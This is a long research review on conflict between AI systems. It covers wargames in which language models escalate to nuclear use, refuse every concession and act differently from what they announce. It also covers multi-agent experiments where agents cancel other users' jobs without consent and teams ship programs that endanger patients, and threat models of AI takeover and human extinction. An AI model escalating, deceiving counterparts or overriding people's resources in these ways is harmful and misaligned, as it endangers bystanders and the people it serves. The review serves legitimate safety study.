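Another proposal is to give an AI a "surrogate goal" by making it care as much about preventing some harmless event as about protecting what its owner values. A rival could then threaten to cause the harmless event and get the same concessions as if it had threatened people. If bargaining failed and the rival carried out its threat, nobody would be hurt. For this to work, the rival would have to believe that the AI really cared about the harmless event, and would have to want concessions more than it wanted to do harm.

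## How current AI models behave in simulated wars and in groups

Nobody has seen two superintelligent AIs bargain or fight, so the nearest evidence comes from experiments in which language models run imaginary countries or share a scarce resource. In the war games, models have often been quick to threaten and slow to back down, but the rules and wording of the game strongly affect how much they escalate. In the group experiments, models often get bad results for the people they serve even when they aren't in conflict with each other.

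### Models as heads of state

The first of these war games, in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), used models that are now old. Eight copies of the same model each governed an imaginary nation for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade deals to nuclear strikes. The researchers tested five models, running each one ten times from each of three starting points: a neutral situation, an invasion and a cyberattack. They did not tell the models that the world was simulated.

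All five models escalated early and kept building up their armed forces, although they could have disarmed. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 used them about once per run when starting from the neutral scenario. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm chose nuclear action about 7% of the time, once explaining, "We have it! Let's use it." That training seems to have made a very large difference. The arms races are harder to interpret because the researchers wrote conflicting aims into some of the nations' descriptions.

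In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), newer models went much further when they led two rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair met six times, and each model played itself once. On every turn, both sides assessed the rival, predicted its next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population.

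Payne reports tactical nuclear use (strikes on military targets) in 95% of the games and threats of a strategic strike on cities in 76%. The first three columns below show the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached each column's level or a higher one.

| Model | Tactical use | Strategic threat | All-out nuclear war | Actions that matched the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 72% |
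| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 75% |

The figures for tactical use may be somewhat too high. Payne's scale places a threat against cities above a tactical strike, so a model that only threatened cities would count as having reached tactical use. He mentions three such threats made before either side had used a nuclear weapon.

The models often believed each other's threats but seldom gave in to them. Opponents rated Claude and GPT-5.2 "highly credible" about half the time and Gemini about a fifth of the time. Yet after a nuclear threat or strike, the other side de-escalated in only 25% of cases. Trust between rivals kept the peace only when they trusted each other to show restraint. When Claude played itself, both sides found each other highly credible, and they reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. Two copies of GPT-5.2 found each other just as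 credible and played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings.

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7% of all choices.

### How much the rules explain

Payne's rules gave the models little reason to make concessions, though he calls the lack of them "somewhat alarming". On each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory, and a side that gained enough won the game. The two sides could not sign a treaty to divide the territory. In one scenario, Payne told the models in the prompt that whoever held more land at the deadline would win everything. The games therefore mostly ruled out the kind of deal that, according to bargaining theory, rivals should prefer to war.

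Another rule directly favoured nuclear use. Threats against cities gained little territory until one side had used a tactical nuclear weapon, after which they had their full effect. The models couldn't see the numbers assigned to the options, but they could see how territory had changed hands after earlier turns.

GPT-5.2 played much more aggressively when games had a deadline. Without one, it lost all four of its games against other models and typically escalated no further than moving tactical weapons forward. With a deadline, it won six games out of eight and typically went as far as threatening cities. Its opponents had learned to predict restraint and didn't anticipate the escalation. But the deadline scenarios also described graver dangers, and one included the warning "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction." Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the effect of the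 deadlines from that of the rest of the scenario.

Payne's simulation also included accidents, which sometimes raised a nuclear-level choice by one to three steps. A LessWrong critique, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that his totals count 46 of these forced escalations as the models' own behaviour. Accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, both by raising GPT-5.2's choices, and Gemini chose the third deliberately. The objection holds for GPT-5.2, which never chose the highest level itself. It is weaker for the models as a group, because accidents affected only about 7% of choices and could happen only after a model had already made a nuclear threat or gone further.

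### The same decision in other words

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, found far less nuclear use. It gave eight models 151 scenarios in many versions and asked every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

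The two experiments test different things, so this doesn't show that Payne was wrong. Jensen and colleagues asked single multiple-choice questions, so the models never faced retaliation or a position that worsened from turn to turn. They also had no human answers for comparison. They cite an earlier US-China war game by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

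The models often answered the same question differently from one run to the next. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This inconsistency would make it harder for AIs to build trust by reading each other's code, because a rival with an exact copy of such a model could test it thousands of times and still learn only how likely it was to attack.

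The same benchmark included questions on whether a state should cooperate with an arms-control agreement. GLM-4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to cooperate about 70% of the time, while GPT-5.2 cooperated in 56% of its answers. These refusals may be partly due to the lack of a middle option. When the researchers let the models reject the listed choices in a small sample of questions, the models did so in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and in all 14 they proposed conditional cooperation. Two AIs that distrust each other would need conditional promises, though proposing one in a single answer is much easier than agreeing on its terms with a rival.

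The language a model reasons in can affect whether it recommends a nuclear launch. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear power on the last move of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. Each model answered 30 times per scenario in each of four languages. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. When its side was already winning easily, it did so in 40% of English runs and no Japanese ones. Five other models recommended a launch in most runs in every language.

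A follow-up used the scenario in which Claude's side was winning easily. Adding an instruction to write all its analysis in English more than doubled the launch rate, from 40% to 93%, though the instruction had no bearing on the stakes. With the same English prompt and an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. The prompts told the models that their leaders expected them to win and that a launch would win at once, so the high rates are weak evidence of how they would act in a war in which the enemy could strike back.

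### Sharing something scarce

Models also differ in how readily they cooperate outside war games. In a 2025 tournament that Payne ran with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, models made nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative even when opponents exploited them. Google's Gemini took advantage of cooperative opponents and punished those that defected, and Anthropic's Claude adapted to the opponent. A cooperative AI might do well with another cooperative AI but lose heavily to one that exploits it.

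Most real disputes are less stark than a prisoner's dilemma. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied teams in which each agent served a different person but all shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or a queue for software changes. It compared these teams with a single agent that served everyone, using up to five models and 77 scenarios, usually with 20 runs each. The teams did worse overall in all four settings. The table shows how close Claude Opus 5 came to the best possible result in three of them.

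| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | One agent per person | One agent per person, with better rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | Better than one agent for everyone, in groups of four or eight |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 70% | 95% |
| Software queue | 92% | 81% | 97% |

The better rules were simple. For the computing budget, the researchers added a team leader and told it to rank jobs by value. In the clinic, they told agents to book urgent patients on the same day and to act on information from other callers. In the software queue, they gave everyone the same order of priority. The agents could cooperate well, but they did not work out a good system for themselves.

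Messaging did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents succeeded in 69% of runs when they could message one another and 81% of comparable runs when they could not, though they could still read shared notes. In the group orders, the agent responsible often placed the order before reading the request that mattered. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages rescued 73% of Opus 5's failed runs, compared with 46% when the researchers simply ran them again.

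In the computing-budget scenario, the GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with interference usually had a higher total score than other runs of the same scenario, so training agents on group results alone might encourage interference. Paliskara and colleagues used another AI to judge consent and did not check its judgements against human ones.

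These were mild conflicts with room for compromise. For sharper conflicts, Paliskara and colleagues point to Anthropic research from August 2026, which found that agents with incompatible goals could easily end up in a "turf war". Scarcity also seems to matter. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) describes agents that each decided when to use a resource without knowing its capacity. Using a mix of models that learned from experience brought overload close to zero when the resource was plentiful, but made it worse when the resource was scarce.

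Similar AIs can also fail by reacting in the same way. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), a shared traffic warning sent the agents towards the busier road. In mixed groups with a large share of agents, people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80. If several countries relied on copies of one model, a single false alarm could lead them all to react in the same way.

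### Harm that nobody chose

A group of AIs can hurt bystanders even when all its members want the same thing. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. The researchers tested five models, running each about 30 times as a single agent and about 30 times as a team of one manager and eight programmers.

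With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. For the two weakest models, the gap was five points or less. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at three points. The gap therefore did not consistently grow or shrink with the model's ability.

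Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group tends to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it would harm patients, or to fix it when they noticed. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, though the link was weaker in the news task. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and give the whole team a written safety standard.

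The experiment is relevant to how AIs might treat people during a war, but not to why they would fight, because all the agents were Claude models with a common goal. If one AI chose targets, another planned routes and a third managed supplies, each might leave protecting civilians to the others, even if it would have protected civilians when working alone.

### What might carry over to superintelligent AIs

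Language models lose nothing in a simulated war, but a superintelligence in a real one would risk its own hardware and whatever else it valued, which should make it more careful about those things. Current models already seem to treat games differently from real decisions. Touchent found that several refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the decision was presented as a move in an academic game. The war games may therefore exaggerate what models would do in a real crisis, unless a model mistook the crisis for a game.

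A superintelligence's decisions about war would presumably not depend on the language it was thinking in, but being more consistent would not necessarily make it less aggressive. In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers about escalation and also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, though in only 1.9% of cases.

Models may also escalate because of the text they were trained on. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that published writing on nuclear strategy dwells on threats and resolve, while governments discuss their doubts in private. They also object that games between models can't show how people would behave in a crisis. That is a good reason not to use such games to predict human wars, but it matters much less for predicting how AIs would behave.

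The Japanese results fit the idea that the text a model learns from affects how it behaves. In the scenario where Claude Sonnet was winning easily, its reasoning used moral language in 80% of Japanese runs and 43% of English ones, although the prompt contained no moral language. In the English runs, Claude launched in one of the 13 where its reasoning used moral language and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. A future AI that learned strategy mainly by competing against other AIs might depend less on human war stories, but it might also lose the moral ideas that came with human writing.

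The group failures may be more likely than the nuclear strikes to recur among more advanced AIs, because they arise from divided work and missing information, which even very capable AIs would face. Superintelligent AIs might find the remedies themselves, such as a leader or a common set of rules. These are easy to impose on one company's agents but much harder to impose on rivals that do not trust each other.

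The largest gap in the evidence is that it doesn't show how models with lasting goals would behave. The models in these games pursued territory because a prompt told them to, and that aim ended with the game. The theory of preventive war is about agents that care what happens to them after a rival grows stronger. Payne found talk of closing windows of opportunity in every game about a shift in power, but in one passage Claude cites the scenario's statement that the chance may not come again, so it may have been following the scenario's wording.

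GPT-5.2's behaviour under deadlines also complicates the proposal to build AIs that care mainly about the near future. An AI that cared about nothing after a fixed date could become reckless as that date approached, because it would have little future left to protect. An AI that gave each later year slightly less weight would be safer because it would never reach such a date.

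## How a war between AIs could kill people, and how many

Tests on current models can't show how AIs with lasting goals would fight. We can more easily estimate what their war would do to people, because we know where the chips are, what people need to stay alive, and roughly how much damage existing weapons can do.

"Mass death" can mean very different numbers. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) calls an event a global catastrophe if it kills at least a million people across several regions. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) uses the more common threshold of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people. A war could kill that many and still leave many countries functioning. Civilisation could also collapse everywhere without humanity dying out.

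### People in the way

Two AIs at war would try to destroy each other's computers, many of which are near people. Northern Virginia, part of suburban Washington, has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that attacks on such places would kill residents even if neither AI meant to harm them. If machines did all the fighting, everyone killed would be a civilian. In past wars, according to estimates Turchin and Denkenberger cite, about one civilian died for every combatant, rising to four in the Yugoslav wars of the 1990s.

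Precise weapons spare bystanders only if the attacker knows where its enemy is, and AIs at war would probably hide copies of themselves in many places. Suppose an AI is running at ten of a thousand data centres, its rival can't tell which ten, and each strike kills 500 people. Hitting only the right ten would kill 5,000 people, but hitting all thousand would kill 500,000. Even to have a 90% chance of destroying every copy, the attacker would have to hit about 990 data centres.

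People might do some of the damage themselves. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger expect governments to hunt an escaped AI by every available means, which could include shutting down the internet, cutting off electricity worldwide or even launching nuclear strikes. A government caught between two warring AIs might do the same to stop both.

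Autonomous weapons might also go on killing after the AI that launched them crashed or lost contact with them, with nobody able to call them off. If half the drones in an attack each killed one person, it would take two million drones to kill a million people and 1.6 billion to kill a tenth of humanity. Maas and colleagues thought that drone swarms were unlikely to kill a million people in the near future, partly because a 2019 forecast put worldwide purchases of attack drones at only about 2,000 over ten years. Russia and Ukraine have since built drones by the million, which makes that argument much weaker. Killing a tenth of humanity this way would still take far more factories than exist now.

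### Losing power, food and medicine

A war could kill millions of people just by cutting off their electricity. Nearly all industry depends on electricity, so Jehn and colleagues consider a long blackout the most likely way for a continent or more to lose its industry. A coordinated cyberattack could cause such a blackout. Food would run short as refrigeration and transport failed and farmers ran out of fertiliser. Medicine would run out too. About nine million people have type 1 diabetes, and most of them would die within weeks without insulin.

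Data centres often share a power grid with homes and hospitals, so an AI that cut off its rival's electricity would cut off theirs too. It might hesitate if it needed that grid itself. If each AI had a private power supply, its rival could attack that supply without blacking out a city, but either AI could also attack the public grid without harming itself.

Neutral countries would not be safe either. Turchin and Denkenberger compare a cyberweapon that spreads out of control to nuclear winter, since both can harm countries outside the war. A country with no data centres worth attacking could still lose its banks, its ports or the imports its farmers rely on.

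The war might start too fast for anyone to intervene. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that two AIs could turn to ever stronger cyberattacks, perhaps within milliseconds, in a collapse like the 2010 stock market crash. Physical weapons are much slower. Even a nuclear missile takes about half an hour to reach another continent, so the fastest part of the war would happen in software, and many people might first learn of it when the power failed. Most deaths from hunger and untreated illness would come weeks or months later. The death toll would depend largely on how soon people could restore power and whether the AIs let them.

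### People as targets

In nuclear doctrine, a counter-value attack targets what the enemy cares about, such as its cities, rather than its forces. Threatening a city would put pressure on an AI that cared about people, but not on one that cared only about its chips. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine a hostile AI that threatens to kill everyone with a virus unless a friendly AI gives way. If both AIs cared about people, each could threaten to make people suffer in order to win concessions from the other.

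In the most extreme case, hasty commitments could leave two AIs with doomsday weapons whose terms conflict. Such a weapon would destroy both AIs as well as humanity, so it would be useful only as a threat. As far as anyone knows, nobody has ever built one.

People could also be targets because they belong to the wrong side. If one AI is ordered to kill everyone in group A and the other to kill everyone outside it, every human is a target. Each AI would also be defending the people its rival was trying to kill, so Turchin and Denkenberger go too far when they compare this to a single AI trying to kill everybody. If each AI killed 60% of its targets, 60% of humanity would die. If one AI won early, most of the deaths would be on the losing side.

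Skilled people would be in particular danger. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that an AI in a hurry might cause a global catastrophe to stop research teams from launching competitors. An AI at war would also target the engineers who kept its rival's chips and power stations running, just as armies bomb arms factories. While AIs depended on human workers, each would have a reason to protect its own and to kill its rival's. Both reasons would weaken as robots took over the work.

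An AI could kill people near data centres with ordinary weapons, and might be able to cause a blackout by hacking. It could also blackmail people by threatening to do either. To carry out a threat against all of humanity, or to kill most of the people on two worldwide lists of enemies, it would probably need nuclear or biological weapons, or something nobody has invented yet.

### Why a deal between AIs might not protect people

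Two AIs have a reason to make a deal because both would lose something by fighting, but harm to people adds to that reason only if at least one of the AIs cares about it. Similarly, a factory that doesn't pay for the damage its pollution causes has little reason to stop polluting. Neighbours can sometimes pay the factory to stop, but people might have nothing to offer an AI that it couldn't take.

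The same problem affects how an AI chooses to fight. Suppose a precise attack would use 12 units of resources and kill nobody, while a crude one would use 10 units and kill 100 million people. An indifferent AI would choose the crude attack. If it counted every million deaths as a loss of 0.03 units, the crude attack would total 13 units, and it would choose the precise one. Very slight concern for people could therefore save a huge number of lives, as long as the precise attack needed only slightly more resources. If the precise attack used 20 units, an AI with that much concern would still choose the crude one.

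An AI's concern for people protects them from its own attacks, but it can also give a rival a reason to threaten them. If the AI valued a city's safety at 50 units, a rival able to destroy the city could demand concessions worth nearly 50 to leave it alone. The AI could make such threats pointless by adopting a policy of never giving in. But if the rival doubted that the AI would stick to this policy, it might destroy the city to find out.

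An AI's indifference to people would matter most in a nuclear war. According to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), some scientists argue that even a successful nuclear strike would be "self-assured destruction", because smoke from the enemy's burning cities would ruin the attacker's own harvests. That gives governments a reason for restraint, but an AI doesn't need food. It would lose some solar power and perhaps the workers it still needed, but beyond that, a famine would deter it only if it cared about people.

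### Deaths from nuclear war

A war between AIs could turn nuclear if the AIs controlled nuclear weapons, if they tricked governments into using them, or if governments used them against the AIs. Much of the harm would come from soot that burning cities could send high into the atmosphere, where it would block sunlight and cool the Earth for years. Scientists have combined models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would starve.

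| War | Nuclear weapons used | Direct deaths | People who would starve by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, small | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, medium | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan, large | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies, Russia and China | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The weapons in the last two rows are also more powerful. In every row, famine kills at least nine times as many people as the explosions do, and many of those who starve live in countries that nobody attacked. The models use a population of 6.7 billion, the 2010 total for the countries they cover, so even the largest war leaves about a billion people alive after two years. The number of deaths would be unprecedented and most states would probably collapse, but humans would not go extinct.

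These estimates assume that countries stop trading food. After the large war between India and Pakistan, there would be enough food for everyone if countries shared it equally, and if people wasted nothing and ate all the crops that now feed livestock. So the 2.5 billion deaths would result from how people responded as well as from the cold. If the AIs had also disabled ports, ships and communications, sharing food would be much harder.

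Scientists largely agree that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole planet, but they disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would put there, and so about how cold it would get. Ross reports that university scientists tend to expect severe cooling, while those at the American nuclear weapons laboratories tend not to. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons has influenced their work, but accepts that many of the uncertainties are real. The possible bias is a good reason to check the laboratories' results, but it doesn't show that the results are wrong.

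The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) reviews the evidence without adding new models. Rain and settling remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere can stay for years. Whether it gets that high depends on how much fuel a modern city contains and whether separate fires merge into a firestorm, and past city fires may be a poor guide to either. Uncertainty grows at each step from the explosions to the famine. The review leaves out radioactive fallout, so it can't determine the total death toll.

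According to the National Academies, a country would more likely use about half its arsenal than all of it. Their largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in the table's last row. But those expectations come from human military plans, and AIs might use far more weapons or far fewer. A United Nations panel plans to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war. Until the dispute is resolved, the estimates of direct deaths are more reliable than those of famine, because direct deaths don't depend on what happens to the smoke.

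### Whether it could kill everyone

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines whether an AI that tried to kill everyone could succeed. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American). He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove it by considering how an AI might use nuclear weapons, disease or changes to the climate to kill everyone.

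The team did not think nuclear weapons could kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not irradiate all the farmland. The team thought disease was more dangerous. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it infected, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find another way to kill them. Ordinary global warming would leave habitable places near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a quantity smaller than the world's yearly production of plastic could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

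The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the conclusions of RAND's full report. RAND could not rule out extinction by disease. It called the release of heat-trapping gases "a true extinction threat", which potentially disproved the team's hypothesis, though it was unclear how AI would contribute. Combining methods would make extinction more likely, since a disease would not have to kill everyone if the AI attacked the survivors by another method.

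In all three scenarios, the AI would need to aim for extinction, control the necessary physical systems, deceive or persuade people for long enough, and be able to keep running without them. AIs at war would often not aim for extinction. An AI fighting for chips would have no reason to hunt down isolated villages once it had won. This is a good reason to expect even a terrible war between AIs to leave survivors.

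But *Extinction of the human species* notes that an indifferent AI might wipe us out without aiming to. RAND thought nobody could release enough of the gases by accident, because the project would have to be hidden from people who would stop it. But if people had already lost control of industry to two warring AIs, the AIs would not need to hide anything. Changing the climate that much would probably take years, so it is a danger mainly in a long arms race or after one side has won.

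In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory objects that nothing limits an advanced AI to the three methods RAND considered, and that it could take control first and kill people later. In 1940 Germany bombed Rotterdam, killing about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. The German occupation later killed far more people, including about 100,000 Jews. The example doesn't contradict RAND, which asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, but it shows that few deaths during a war don't guarantee safety afterwards. Unlike the Dutch, people caught between two warring AIs could not stop the attacks by surrendering, because neither AI would be fighting them.

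### How scattered survivors might recover

A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive. The RAND team thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species, according to Scientific American. But the survivors' location matters as much as their number. If the deaths were spread evenly, about 100 people would survive in a city of a million, and only one in a town of 10,000. An island with 5,000 healthy people might have better prospects than 50,000 people scattered across a continent, because the islanders would still have their families, farms and tools.

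RAND also warned that a small population would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. If a surviving community has a 1% chance of dying out each year, its chance of lasting a century is 37%. With ten such communities, the chance that at least one lasts a century is 99% if their fates are independent. A ruined climate or a continuing war would affect them all at once, so the real figure could be much lower.

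No place would be safe from every disaster. Jehn and colleagues reviewed 152 documents on nuclear war, pandemics, cyberattacks and other disasters, and found evidence of resilience to a wider range of them in Australia than anywhere else. But even Australia would need trade and foreign cooperation. Isolation helps an island keep out disease but makes it harder to replace fuel, medicine and machine parts, and a war between AIs could cause disease and shortages at the same time. The reviewers counted any factor that even one document linked to resilience, and they warn against reading their results as a ranking of countries.

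Societies with broad political participation and local decision-making seem to have coped better than others with a severe cold period that began in 536, which is somewhat encouraging. But most of their people were farmers who had never depended on electricity. Nobody has seen an industrial civilisation recover after losing most of its population, so there is much better evidence that humanity would survive a collapse than that it would rebuild.

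### A war that kills few people

A war between AIs might also kill hardly anyone. Turchin and Denkenberger accept that it could be a cyberwar or an economic war of attrition. One AI might erase its rival's hard drives, or insert errors into the code of the team developing it. People might notice only that some services had stopped working.

An AI would have a selfish reason to hack a rival rather than bomb it, because it could use captured chips but not bombed ones. Suppose getting rid of the rival is worth R and its undamaged chips are worth another 50. Bombing is certain to work but destroys the chips, so it is worth R. Hacking has a 60% chance of capturing them and otherwise achieves nothing, so it is worth 0.6 × (R + 50). Hacking is better if R is below 75, and bombing is better if R is above 75. An AI might therefore hack a rival when they are fighting over resources, but bomb one that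 threatened its existence.

A war that began in software might become physical. Turchin and Denkenberger expect the type of war to change whenever one side would benefit, and an AI losing to hackers would have an obvious reason to use missiles. The war would stay nearly bloodless only if the losing AI accepted defeat, had no physical weapons, or lost control of them before it could respond.

### Hardware, lead and speed

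The location of the AIs' chips would largely determine whether a precise war was possible. If the AIs ran in a few known data centres, far from cities and with their own power stations, they could destroy each other with few human deaths. If they were spread across thousands of ordinary buildings, even an AI that tried to spare people might fail. Moving data centres away from cities would help only if the AIs could not copy themselves elsewhere.

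An AI with a large lead might disable its rival before the rival could respond, but a war between AIs of similar strength could be longer and more destructive. Turchin and Denkenberger expect such AIs to put more resources into destructive weapons and fewer into small, precise ones that change an opponent's behaviour. The gaps between today's leading models are short. If they stay short until AIs can fight wars of their own, those wars could be more dangerous for bystanders.

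A fast takeoff would leave the AIs little time to build robot armies or new weapons, but they might still gain control of states' existing nuclear arsenals. A slow takeoff would let both sides arm for years, but it would also give people more time to move hardware, protect power grids and store food.

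## Which conditions would let humanity survive a war between AIs

People would have to live through the fighting, and then the winner, or the AIs that made peace, would have to let them go on living. Even a war that killed hardly anyone could lead to extinction if the winner later built factories over all the farmland, while a winner that cared about people could leave seven billion of them safe after a war that killed a billion.

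The conditions also depend on what counts as survival. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) treats humanity as lost if it dies out, shrinks drastically for thousands of years, or can no longer make meaningful choices. By this standard, humanity can survive AIs holding political power, as long as people keep a good deal of freedom in their own lives.

### Four line-ups

People's chances depend first on what each side's AI cares about.

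| Line-up | During the war | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All sides aligned | Every side tries to spare people | People are safe whoever wins |
| One side aligned | One side tries to spare people | Depends on who wins |
| No side aligned | Nobody protects people for their own sake | Depends on the winner's goals |
| AIs loyal to rival states | Each side protects its own people | The losers depend on the winning government |

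The first line-up is the safest, although benevolent AIs might still fight if they distrusted each other. The main danger is a long war. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that communism promised workers better lives, but the Soviet Union spent much of its wealth on a Cold War that put the whole world at risk. An AI might likewise put off doing any good until it had won, and keep putting it off as long as it could imagine another rival.

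If only one side is aligned, it would defend people but might lose. If neither side is aligned, people's survival depends on whether a misaligned AI has some reason to spare them, such as a slight concern for their welfare.

AIs loyal to rival states would treat the enemy's population as targets or obstacles. Human governments have usually let most of a defeated population live, so humanity would probably survive unless the war itself destroyed too much. But this assumes that the AIs stay loyal. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration has announced it will pursue global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. If both states' AIs turned out, perhaps during the war, to have goals of their own, neither side would be aligned.

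### Whether several AIs are safer than one

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that several AIs would be safer than one. In their example, each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that humanity's ruler will be friendly, whereas if many AIs coexist, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side. They accept that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of a long war between AIs, and that if such wars were likely enough, it might be safer to take the risk once, with a single AI.

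In a later reply to critics, Goldstein, Cappelen and Hawthorne argue that if the AIs bargain instead of fighting, the aligned tenth should end up with about a tenth of all resources. A cautious person would prefer that to a 10% chance of everything, just as most people would rather have $1 million than a one-in-ten chance of $10 million. The preference should be even stronger when survival is at stake, because keeping everyone alive would take far less than a tenth of what superintelligent AIs could produce.

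Cappelen and colleagues then give three reasons why this argument may fail. The AIs may fight instead of bargaining. It may be easy for misaligned AIs to destroy humanity even when aligned ones exist. And the constraints that keep AIs aligned may also make them less capable, which would weaken their bargaining position. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to say which future is safer, so Goldstein now seems less confident than in the earlier draft.

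Having more AIs also makes it more likely that at least one will start a war. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) conjectures that some conflict is unavoidable if even one of several AIs would lose nothing by trying to seize power, because its attempt could draw in the others. If each of ten AIs had an independent 10% chance of being such an aggressor, the chance of at least one would be 65%. Each AI's chance could well be higher than 10%. A Google DeepMind paper, *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026), argues that current research mostly develops agents that treat the world as a fixed source of feedback, and that a superintelligence built this way would probably not cooperate.

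### Ten AIs may not be ten separate chances

If each of ten AIs has a 10% chance of being aligned, humanity has a 65% chance of at least one ally, since the chance that all ten are misaligned is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35%. With five AIs, the chance of an ally would be 41%. These figures hold only if the AIs turn out well or badly independently of one another. If they all share the same flaws, so that either all ten are aligned or none is, the chance of an ally stays at 10%.

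Software engineers have tried to make programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, hoping the teams would make different mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts that when Knight and Leveson tested this idea, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by 23 AI models, and many of those also failed on the same inputs.

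Copies of a single model add very little variety. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten agents built on the same model had the forecasting power of only about 1.4 independent forecasters. The usual formula for this equivalent number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their errors, here about 0.68. As a group, the ten agents were right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent alone.

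Models from different companies also make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. By the same formula, three models with a correlation of 0.78 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The likely causes include overlapping training text and similar human feedback training and designs. The correlations probably overstate how many flaws the models share, because an unforeseeable event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found on three other datasets that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes, so the problem may get worse as AI improves.

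These experiments measured wrong answers, and wrong goals might be more or less correlated than wrong answers are. But training text and human feedback also shape an AI's goals, so it is implausible that the ten AIs' goals would be fully independent. Suppose there is a 70% chance that some shared cause decides the outcome for all ten AIs, and a 30% chance that each turns out well or badly independently. The chance of at least one ally is then 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.65, or about 27%.

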